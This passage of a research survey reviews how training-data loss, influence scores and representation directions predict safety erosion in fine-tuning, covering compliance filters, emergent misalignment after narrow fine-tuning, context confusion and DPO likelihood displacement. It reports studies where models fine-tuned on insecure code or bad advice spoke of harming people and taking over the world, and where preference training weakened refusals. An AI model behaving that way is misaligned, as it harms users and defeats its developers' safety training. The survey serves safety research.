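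Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, also found that fine-tuned models still separated harmful from harmless requests but had become more compliant. They use this to score training data. First, they take 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and average the model's internal states over each kind of answer. The difference between the two averages is the compliance direction. They measure it in the layer that separates compliant answers from refusals most clearly. An example's score is:

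score = position of the training answer along the direction − position of the model's own answer

A high score means the training answer looks more compliant than the one the model would have written. Zhang and colleagues estimate how compliant the model's own answer would look from the model's state at the end of the prompt, so they don't have to generate an answer to every prompt.

They compared DataShield with earlier filters on 10,000 examples from Alpaca and 10,000 from Dolly, each time removing the 20% that the filter ranked highest. The table gives the share of harmful requests in one test set that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully after training on the remaining 80%. Before fine-tuning, the share was 11.0%. The times are for scoring 10,000 Alpaca examples with a similar model.

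| Filter | Signal | Alpaca | Dolly | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61.8% | 80.5% | None |
| GradSafe | Gradient direction | 58.3% | 78.8% | 6.5 hours |
| Bi-Anchoring | Gradient direction in the first ten tokens | 52.0% | 71.5% | 3.5 hours |
| SEAL | Difference in loss between two models | 42.5% | 53.8% | 40 hours |
| LARF | Internal representations | 39.5% | 50.3% | 0.17 hours |
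| DataShield | Internal representations | 32.5% | 47.0% | 0.5 hours |

The two filters based on representations did best and were by far the fastest, but none of the filters was sufficient. Even with DataShield, training on Dolly more than quadrupled the share of harmful answers. The comparison doesn't include a run with a random fifth of the examples removed, and the tables report safety and speed but not performance on useful tasks. Some figures for Qwen2.5 on Dolly are identical to those for Llama-3, probably by mistake, so the results for Llama-3.1 are more reliable.

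The weak results for gradient direction may not apply to SafeTulu, which uses the whole text. Reddy and colleagues also tested the scoring rule behind Bi-Anchoring, and SafeTulu beat it on all four models. Neither study compares SafeTulu with DataShield. The list of top-ranked examples is sensitive whichever score a developer uses, because someone could deliberately train on it.

### Disagreement about short answers

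Zhang and colleagues' findings on Dolly are nearly the opposite of Bach and colleagues'. The examples that DataShield rates as risky have long answers and are mostly brainstorming and open-ended questions. Classification tasks and questions about a given text, which are overrepresented in the high-norm group, are mostly low-risk. Both teams checked their scores by fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the lowest scores, it answered 10.2% of the harmful requests in the same test set, compared with 26.8% after training on random examples.

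The studies used the same model and the same safety classifier, but different harmful requests, learning rates and numbers of examples. The high-norm group also contains many examples from other categories, and these could be causing the harm. In DataShield's test, incoherent replies might make training on short answers look safer than it is, but they should then have had the same effect on the high-norm group. The MedQA results of Cao and colleagues fit DataShield better, since MedQA consists of closed exam questions and training on it weakened no model's refusals.

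Researchers could settle this by training one model on short classification answers and another on equally short answers from other categories. Until then, developers should not treat short or long answers as risky in general.

### What raw loss adds

None of these studies varied loss while holding length and format fixed, so it is still unknown whether raw loss has any predictive value of its own. A difference in loss between two models is more promising, because it contains information about direction. Wang and colleagues show that, for small changes in the parameters, the effect of training on an example is closely related to such a difference. If one version of a model refuses reliably and another has weakened refusals, their result implies:

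risk of an example ≈ loss under the safer version − loss under the less safe version

A long brainstorming answer might have a loss of 1.9 under the safer version of the model and 1.5 under the less safe version. Its risk is the difference, +0.4, so training on it should move the model toward the less safe version. A one-word answer with losses of 4.0 and 4.1 has a risk of −0.1, even though its raw loss is much higher. This risk is a form of excess loss, and computing it takes only two forward passes per example. Wang and colleagues use the relation to interpret their gradient-based score, so the simple difference would need to be tested separately. SEAL, which also relies on a difference in loss, did better than both gradient filters in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but it was slow because it trains another model to rank the examples.

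To test raw loss directly, researchers would pair Dolly examples that match in task type, answer length and format but differ in loss. They would train one set of models on the higher-loss example from each pair and another set on the lower-loss examples, with about ten seeds per set. They would then measure how often each set complies with harmful and harmless requests, and how coherent its replies are. If both sets complied with harmful requests equally often, loss would only be a proxy for length or format.

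Researchers could test the format explanation by training a third set of models on the same short answers but changing the prompts, for example by adding a request for a one-word reply. The request should lower the loss without changing the answers. If it also protected refusals, developers could keep these examples instead of deleting them.

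## Whether loss predicts broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated topics. This effect, called emergent misalignment, usually grows as training loss falls, so total loss is a fair guide to how far it has progressed for a given model and dataset. However, the loss on a single example predicts almost nothing about how much that example contributes to the effect. Influence scores predict this better because they account for the direction of the example's update, but they can also miss sound examples that teach the model something it later applies in the wrong context.

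Jan Betley and colleagues discovered broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. On unrelated questions, the model talked about harming people and taking over the world, whereas models trained on secure code did not. Researchers usually test for this effect with open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge or threshold is used on the same answers, so rates from different studies are not comparable.

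### The total loss of a run

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that, for most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rises roughly logarithmically as training loss falls. Each halving of the loss adds about the same amount of misalignment. If a fall from 1.6 to 0.8 added 10 points, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 would add about another 10. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and the smaller Phi-4 on insecure code and bad advice about money, medicine and cars. In some cases the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off, which makes the relation harder to see.

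They also looked for a way to teach the model the narrow task with less of the broad harm. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using schedules that raised and lowered the learning rate at different times. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score, and recorded the largest gap in score. A large gap would suggest that some schedule had led to a better-aligned solution.

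| Test questions | Number | Correlation between loss and alignment score | Largest gap, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 24 | 0.44 | 14.4 |
| Harmfulness | 320 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| General user questions | 24 | 0.42 | 9.9 |
| General user questions | 200 | 0.51 | 4.1 |

On 24 evaluation questions, some runs seemed much better aligned than expected from their loss. Most of that advantage disappeared with more questions, so it was probably noise.

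The search covered only one model, one dataset and LoRA training. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate setting had very similar loss curves, so they may all have led to the same solution. Loss also falls as training goes on, so these correlations cannot separate the effect of fitting the data closely from that of training longer.

The relation between loss and broad misalignment also depends on the content of the data. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions online. The most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, but the most downvoted answers to the same questions caused more. The same loss, such as 0.5, may therefore accompany more misalignment on one dataset than on another.

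### Why broad misalignment may be easier to learn

A model can learn to give bad medical advice by becoming harmful in general or only on medical questions. Both solutions fit the training examples, which are all medical. According to a summary by Reddy and colleagues, Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that models tend toward the general solution because it is more stable, has a lower loss and matters more for predicting pretraining text. Models can learn the narrow solution if the training objective also penalizes KL divergence from the original model. If the general solution has the lower loss, reducing the loss should move the model toward it, which fits the trend Zhang and colleagues found.

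Later experiments suggest that the general solution is less general than its name implies. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the direction in a model's internal states that separates misaligned from aligned answers. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, cut misalignment by about half on average.

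The kind of task also affects how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) crossed three topics with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarizing. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. In an artificial language with six tasks, it spread furthest from the tasks the model already did well before the harmful fine-tuning. If that holds for real data, low loss before fine-tuning could be a warning sign, but six artificial tasks are weak evidence.

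### Misalignment that appears after the task is learned

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a much weaker link between learning the task and becoming misaligned. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. In the runs that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint where its misalignment did not differ significantly from that of its secure copy. The average correlation between misalignment and task progress was 0.07.

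Their result is compatible with the logarithmic trend because they measured progress with a test of the skill, not loss. Once a model almost always writes insecure code, its loss can still halve several times even though its test score cannot rise much further. Recording the loss at the same checkpoints would show whether it kept falling while misalignment grew.

Stopping early worked quite well for code. In five of the seven affected runs, a checkpoint with at least 90% of the skill showed no significant misalignment. The right step to stop at varied, though. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, and at step 12 the model had only 75% of the skill. Checkpoints with no significant misalignment may also have had small effects that 720 sampled answers per model could not detect.

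All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. The advice resembles the harmful answers that the test is meant to detect, so a model that learns to give the advice largely learns to give those answers too.

Other signals from the training run have been less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found no spike in the gradient norm that clearly marked the onset of misalignment, although earlier work had reported one. The researchers also trained a misaligned model on good financial advice, and it seemed to recover within 40 examples and to resist further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

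Longer training can also make a countermeasure fail. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining a model's internal features prevented misalignment for one epoch, but misalignment returned when training continued for several epochs.

### How to compute an influence score

The total loss does not reveal which examples are responsible. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied this with influence scores, which estimate how much each training example changes a chosen behavior. They used three sets of harmful advice about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 training examples, and mostly trained OLMo 3 7B. They calculated the scores as follows:

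1. Fine-tune the model on the whole dataset for one epoch.
2. Have it answer each of 44 test questions ten times, and have another model score the answers for alignment.
3. Subtract the average score for each question, so that its better and worse answers have opposite signs.
4. Use these centered scores as weights to combine the gradients of the answers. The result is the behavior gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones.
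5. Compute the gradient of the loss on each training example, using the fine-tuned model.
6. Combine the two gradients into a score.

The standard formula for the last step is:

influence = −(behavior gradient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the example's loss)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which the loss curves steeply. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the loss gradient. H is too large to compute exactly, so Paulo and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. They also tried a simpler score without H, the cosine similarity of the two gradients, and it worked almost as well.

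Suppose a model has two parameters, and moving them in the direction (3, 1) makes misaligned answers more likely. If we ignore curvature, an example whose update is (1, 0) has an influence of 3. An update of (0, 2) is twice as large but has an influence of only 2. An update of (−2, 1) has an influence of −5, so it makes the model better aligned.

### Removing examples and retraining

To test the scores, Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model. They did this 12 times for each condition, combining four random initializations with three data orderings. The table gives approximate results for career advice.

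| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers, rated all the advice as unsafe. Paulo and colleagues used its probabilities to rank the examples, but the ranking had little effect here, so how harmful an example looks is a poor predictor of how much it contributes to misalignment.

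Leaving out the most influential examples reduced misalignment by 5 points, but leaving out the least influential ones increased it by almost 10. The least influential answers may dilute the effect of the others because they are milder. One of them recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. One of the most influential answers tells a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency.

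When the researchers divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence score and trained a model on each, misalignment rose fairly steadily from the least to the most influential group. Training on the lowest group produced about 20 points less misalignment than training on a random tenth of the examples, and training on the highest produced about 20 points more.

Filtering cannot make this data safe, because even the least influential examples misaligned the model. Some examples are also more influential partly because they teach the narrow task better. The model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time after training on only the least influential fifth, compared with about 95% after training on all the data.

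Paulo and colleagues used the same questions to compute the scores and to evaluate the models, so the scores might simply fit the test. To check this, they computed scores from half the questions and tested on all of them, and the results were much the same.

The scores transfer poorly between models. Rankings from the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores was usually less effective than filtering it with OLMo's own. By contrast, one small model's gradients had been enough to build SafeTulu for four different models.

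### Testing loss and length

Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples in all three datasets by training loss, removed increasing shares from the top or bottom of the ranking or at random, retrained, and compared the resulting misalignment. They did the same for length and for the influence scores. Their appendix figure shows that removing the most and the least influential examples led to clearly different rates of misalignment, but for loss and length the difference was small or absent.

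This is the best available evidence that an example's raw loss does not predict how much it contributes to emergent misalignment. However, every example in each of the three datasets was a short piece of bad advice on one topic, so the losses may have varied less than in a mixture of refusals, chat and code. Paulo and colleagues call the measure "training loss" without naming the checkpoint, and they did not test excess loss.

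Gradient direction can also distinguish harmful from harmless training data. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples with those of harmful answers from a misaligned model. Gradient similarity to the harmful answers separated insecure from secure examples with an AUC of 0.865 for Mistral, but only 0.604 for Qwen.

Telling bad examples from good ones is different from finding the examples that cause the most misalignment. When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad career advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing the top fifth of examples as ranked by EK-FAC led to slightly less misalignment than removing the top fifth as ranked by WildGuard.

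### Evidence from single tokens

Paulo and colleagues found that influential advice tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these traits explained only part of the scores. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the source of the effect in individual words. They took a Llama model that 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice had misaligned, and scored each token in most of the training responses:

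token score = log-probability after fine-tuning − log-probability before

This is how far fine-tuning lowered the token's loss, or the excess loss relative to the original model with the sign reversed.

The top 5% of tokens held 32% of the total score. In Llama, these were more often words of unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", than medical terms. Rare tokens have more room to improve, and the scores correlated with the original loss at 0.68. Adjusting for rarity left the pattern in place in Llama but largely removed it in Qwen.

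Masud and Parvez then trained fresh, smaller models on the same text but excluded the highest-scoring 40% of tokens from the loss. The last column shows the models' perplexity on held-out bad advice.

| Tokens left out of the loss | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen | Perplexity, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% | 6.3 |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% | Not given |
| Highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 12.5 |

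The effect on misalignment is large, but leaving out a random 40% of tokens is not an equal comparison. The top 10% of tokens alone held half of the total score, so leaving out the top 40% removed far more of what the model would have learned. Perplexity rose from 6.3 to 12.5, an increase of about 0.7 in mean loss, so some of the improvement may come from learning less overall, as the relation between total loss and misalignment would predict. On medical terms, however, perplexity rose only from 3.9 to 5.4, so the model had still learned much of the content.

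A better control would be to stop an ordinary run at the same held-out loss as the masked run and compare their misalignment. The masking results also come from only one run per condition and eight test questions. If they replicate, the change in loss may predict misalignment better than the loss itself. Researchers could check this for whole examples by ranking the career advice examples by how much fine-tuning lowered their loss, then repeating the removal test.

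### Influence on a concept

An influence score depends on the answers used to compute it, and it may pick out training examples that merely share those answers' wording or topic. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the answers with a direction in the model's internal states that represents a trait such as "evil". Their score estimates how much an example strengthens the model's activity along that direction.

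Concept influence was tested on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, by removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining. It worked better than ordinary influence scores on all four, but was just as slow, taking about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples.

Two simpler versions don't need parameter gradients. One measures how much further the training answer lies along the direction than the model's own answer does, much as DataShield does for compliance, and took 142 seconds. The other uses only the training answer's position and took 57 seconds. Both worked well when the flawed data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. On mathematics solutions with deliberate mistakes, the fastest version sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples.

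Kowal and colleagues also applied the methods to OASST1, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the fastest method ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Because even full fine-tuning caused little harm, this result is only weak evidence of how well the method would work on a more dangerous mixture.

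### When every example is sound

All these methods are meant to find examples that push a model toward harm, but an example can be right in its own context and still teach behavior that is wrong elsewhere. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* calls this context confusion. For instance, keeping research data helps reproducibility, but keeping data about a mobile app's users may violate their privacy. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generate 1,000 sound training examples for each of three topics and removed the few that a judge considered misaligned. They then fine-tuned two Qwen and two Llama models and asked them questions from a context where the same behavior would be wrong.

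| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | Physical safety (Qwen) | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | Physical safety (Llama) | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

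No model gave more than 2% misaligned answers on the usual questions for emergent misalignment, so an influence score based on those questions would have almost no harmful behavior to trace. The internal directions for the three kinds of misalignment were also nearly perpendicular, so a score based on one would probably miss the others. A developer could compute influence on privacy answers, but would first have to suspect that privacy was at risk.

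The effect also occurs with existing data. The researchers selected 391 Dolly examples that ask the model to choose among options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you are worried about a flat tire. A model trained on them gave more unfair answers about groups of people, such as which applicants to avoid hiring, than one trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

Context confusion seems to occur because the model represents the training and test questions similarly. When the researchers made these representations less similar during fine-tuning, misalignment fell substantially in most settings. With this change, mean training loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning, so weaker learning may again explain part of the improvement.

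Checking a dataset as a whole may reveal risks that checking single examples does not. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a sample of a dataset and rate how strongly and broadly it pushed toward bad behavior. They combined these ratings with how often each failure had occurred in other runs and how the target model behaved before training. The forecasts, which did not use loss, had an AUC of 0.80 on new models and datasets, compared with 0.65 for the best result from simply asking a leading model. Removing examples the method flagged often improved scores on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

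Li and colleagues measured how close 822 chat prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal representations, for 12 combinations of model and flawed dataset. The closer a prompt was to the average training prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The correlation for single prompts is probably weaker, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each model. A developer could still find contexts at risk by ranking a large collection of prompts by this distance and testing the closest ones before and after fine-tuning.

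## How to read the loss of preference pairs

The loss on a preference pair measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely. In one experiment, this caused training meant to strengthen refusals to weaken them. A high loss on a pair the model has not trained on suggests that the pair is hard to learn. Dropping the hardest pairs has improved some chat models, but later studies disagree about which pairs to drop, and one model became much worse at mathematics.

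### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference. The loss on a pair is:

margin = β × (change in log p(preferred) − change in log p(rejected))

DPO loss = −log σ(margin), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

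Each change is the response's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it equals the per-example loss times the number of tokens, with the sign reversed. The constant β sets how far the model must move from the reference to reach a given margin. The function σ converts the margin into the model's implied probability that a rater would choose the preferred response.

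At the start of DPO training, the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. These baseline losses therefore contain no information about individual pairs, unlike those of ordinary examples.

The table follows one pair through two invented training runs, with β set to 0.1.

| | Before training | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
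| Log-probability of the preferred response | −60 | −52 | −68 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −70 | −82 | −98 |
| Margin | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In run A, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. In run B, both became less likely, but the rejected response fell further, so the margin and the loss are the same as in run A. Run B's preferred response is about 3,000 times less likely than before training. If it has 50 tokens, its per-example loss has risen only from 1.20 to 1.36, which is easy to overlook.

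The loss also determines a pair's weight in the gradient, which is 1 − e^(−loss). This weight is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.12 once the loss has fallen to 0.13. A pair with a margin of −5.5 has a loss of 5.5 and a weight of almost 1, the maximum. If its label is wrong, it pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

### Measuring difficulty with held-out losses

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, looked for pairs that are hard for a model to learn. They trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each on ten different subsets of the data. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the training step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, so difficulty is at least partly a stable property of a pair.

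Finding this step requires scoring every pair after every update. Gao and colleagues therefore use a substitute called validation loss, which is the DPO loss under models that have not trained on the pair. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Divide the pairs at random into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half with DPO, and compute its loss on every pair in the other half.
3. Repeat this with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.
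4. Keep the pairs with the lowest averages, usually half of the dataset, and train a new model on them from easiest to hardest.

For each of the four models, a pair's average validation loss had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the average step at which the model learned the pair. Both measures come from margins on held-out pairs, so some agreement is expected. Validation loss is therefore a good replacement for the learning step, but it doesn't explain why a pair is difficult. The six extra runs on half the data take about as much computation as three ordinary epochs.

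Gao and colleagues tested Selective DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs built from AI ratings of several models' answers. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. The win rate rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% with Selective DPO for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The paper reports these gains as 9–16%, but they are percentage points. The scores for ordinary DPO came from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap.

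In a more controlled experiment, four models were trained on two datasets with a learning rate tuned for ordinary DPO. Every model did better without the hardest 40% or 50% of pairs. Results were similar whether the remaining pairs were in random order or sorted from easiest to hardest, so excluding the hard pairs mattered more than ordering the rest.

### Why hard pairs might do harm

Gao and colleagues tested several explanations on Mistral-7B with a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla:

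- **Wrong labels.** They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still declined when training reached those pairs.
- **Distribution shift.** Hard pairs might differ so much from easy ones that the model forgets what it learned earlier. Mixing random pairs into every batch did not help.
- **Learning rate.** Raising or lowering it neither prevented nor delayed the decline.

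The label test makes it unlikely that most of the hard pairs had wrong labels, but a harmful minority could still be wrong. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, swapping every label would leave three quarters wrong. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, the researchers corrected only the labels that a reward model disagreed with, and the win rate rose by less than one point. This is better evidence against wrong labels, provided the reward model was usually right.

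They favor the explanation that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of the Argilla pairs, starting with the easiest, and fitted a curve to the results of ten runs per model. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. This rise with model size supports the capacity explanation, although the evidence comes from one model family and one small dataset. The 7-billion model also did slightly worse when the pairs were ranked by the 3-billion model instead of a model of its own size, so a ranking from a small model is usable but not ideal.

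The examples suggest that pairs can be hard for more than one reason. In the easiest Argilla pairs, the rejected response was full of giggling and stage directions. Pairs near the point where performance began to decline had correct labels but required skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. At least two of the three hardest pairs seemed mislabeled, with a rambling response marked as better than a short correct one. Hard and easy pairs differed little in response length or in the score gap from a reward model or GPT-4.

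So a filter that removes hard pairs can remove much of a category. Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K after training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Some of its answers were correct but in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs raised its accuracy to 28.6%. The other three models lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points.

### Replications and disagreements

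In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models with Selective DPO, using the published validation losses where possible. The table compares their AlpacaEval 2 win rates with the original ones. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

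| Study and starting model | DPO | Selective DPO | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Pang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Pang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6% | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
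| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.3% | 1.1% | 19.5% | 3.3% |

The replication also found a large gain for Llama-3-8B in the raw win rate, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses, which probably explains much of the gain in the replication. The differences for Mistral and Qwen are small enough to be noise. The Instruct model's win rate of 1.1% looks more like the result of a failed training run than of removing hard pairs.

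Pang and colleagues argue that developers should keep hard pairs but train on them differently. They define a hard pair as one whose two responses have almost the same rating. They first train with DPO on the other pairs, then use supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses of the hard pairs, which make up about an eighth of UltraFeedback. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered the win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 20.4% to 16.6%. Treating half of the pairs as hard lowered the length-controlled win rate to 3.8%.

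Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Gao and colleagues. They computed margins with a model that had already been through preference training and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. These pairs have the highest DPO loss under that model, because the loss falls as the margin rises. They then trained a different model on them. On four datasets, its length-controlled win rate was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10%, and about equal to or higher than with all the data. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so no single comparison is convincing, but the selected pairs did better than the random ones on all four datasets.

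Their comparison also included a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues, which did no better than random selection. However, they describe the method as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, and they kept only 10% of the data, so the comparison is a poor test of Selective DPO.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that preference pairs with mid-range influence scores work best. The score here estimates how much training on a pair would reduce the DPO loss on a validation set. Training on the lowest-scoring third of pairs made held-out margins worse. Training on the highest-scoring third increased the average margin, but the held-out loss eventually rose, apparently because a few pairs gained very large margins while the margins of many others shrank. Training on the middle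 third improved both the average margin and the held-out loss.

Influence scores took about 10 hours to compute for 5,000 pairs and a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers replaced these scores with two measures that took 5 minutes, the margin and a form of excess loss. This excess loss is the DPO loss under the current model minus the loss under a model trained on the validation set. They kept pairs in the middle range of both measures. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the model before preference training, on an earlier version of AlpacaEval.

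| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Middle 64% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The 36% left out | 61.2% | 58.3% |

The sets of pairs selected for different models overlapped only partly, with more overlap between models of the same family. This supports computing the losses with the model that will be trained on the pairs. It also fits Gao and colleagues' finding that keeping only the very easiest pairs worked worse than keeping half.

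*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a mislabeled pair that can look useful for training. A reward model scored the response marked as preferred 6.2 points above the other, although the other was correct. The language model's own margin was −5.5, so it ranked the two correctly. Subtracting the language model's margin from the reward model's gives a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, which would put this pair among the most useful. Huang and colleagues subtract the absolute values instead, which gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Their score therefore favors pairs where the reward model is confident and the language model is undecided.

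The rules for choosing pairs thus conflict, and the studies differ in their models, judges and amounts of data. A fair test would apply every rule to the same model, select the same number of pairs, and include several random selections. Any claimed improvement on DPO also calls for caution, because *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests.

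### Likelihood displacement

In run B, the preferred response became less probable during training, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so when both responses in a pair lose probability, others must gain it. This is harmless if the responses that gain probability mean much the same as the preferred one, but harmful if they mean the opposite.

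Razin and colleagues produced both outcomes with a single prompt and one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability moved mostly to variants such as a lowercase "yes".

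The reason lies in how the model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the product of the two. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the token vectors are (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes". The direction is then (1, −1), and a step of that size changes the logits by:

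- "No": −2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = −2
- "Never": −3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −4
- "Yes": 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = +2

The probability of the rejected response, "Never", falls by more than that of the preferred response, "No", so the margin grows and the loss falls, but the probability of "Yes" rises. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the meaning they share.

### How preference training weakened refusals

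Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliant answers. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused often, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests.

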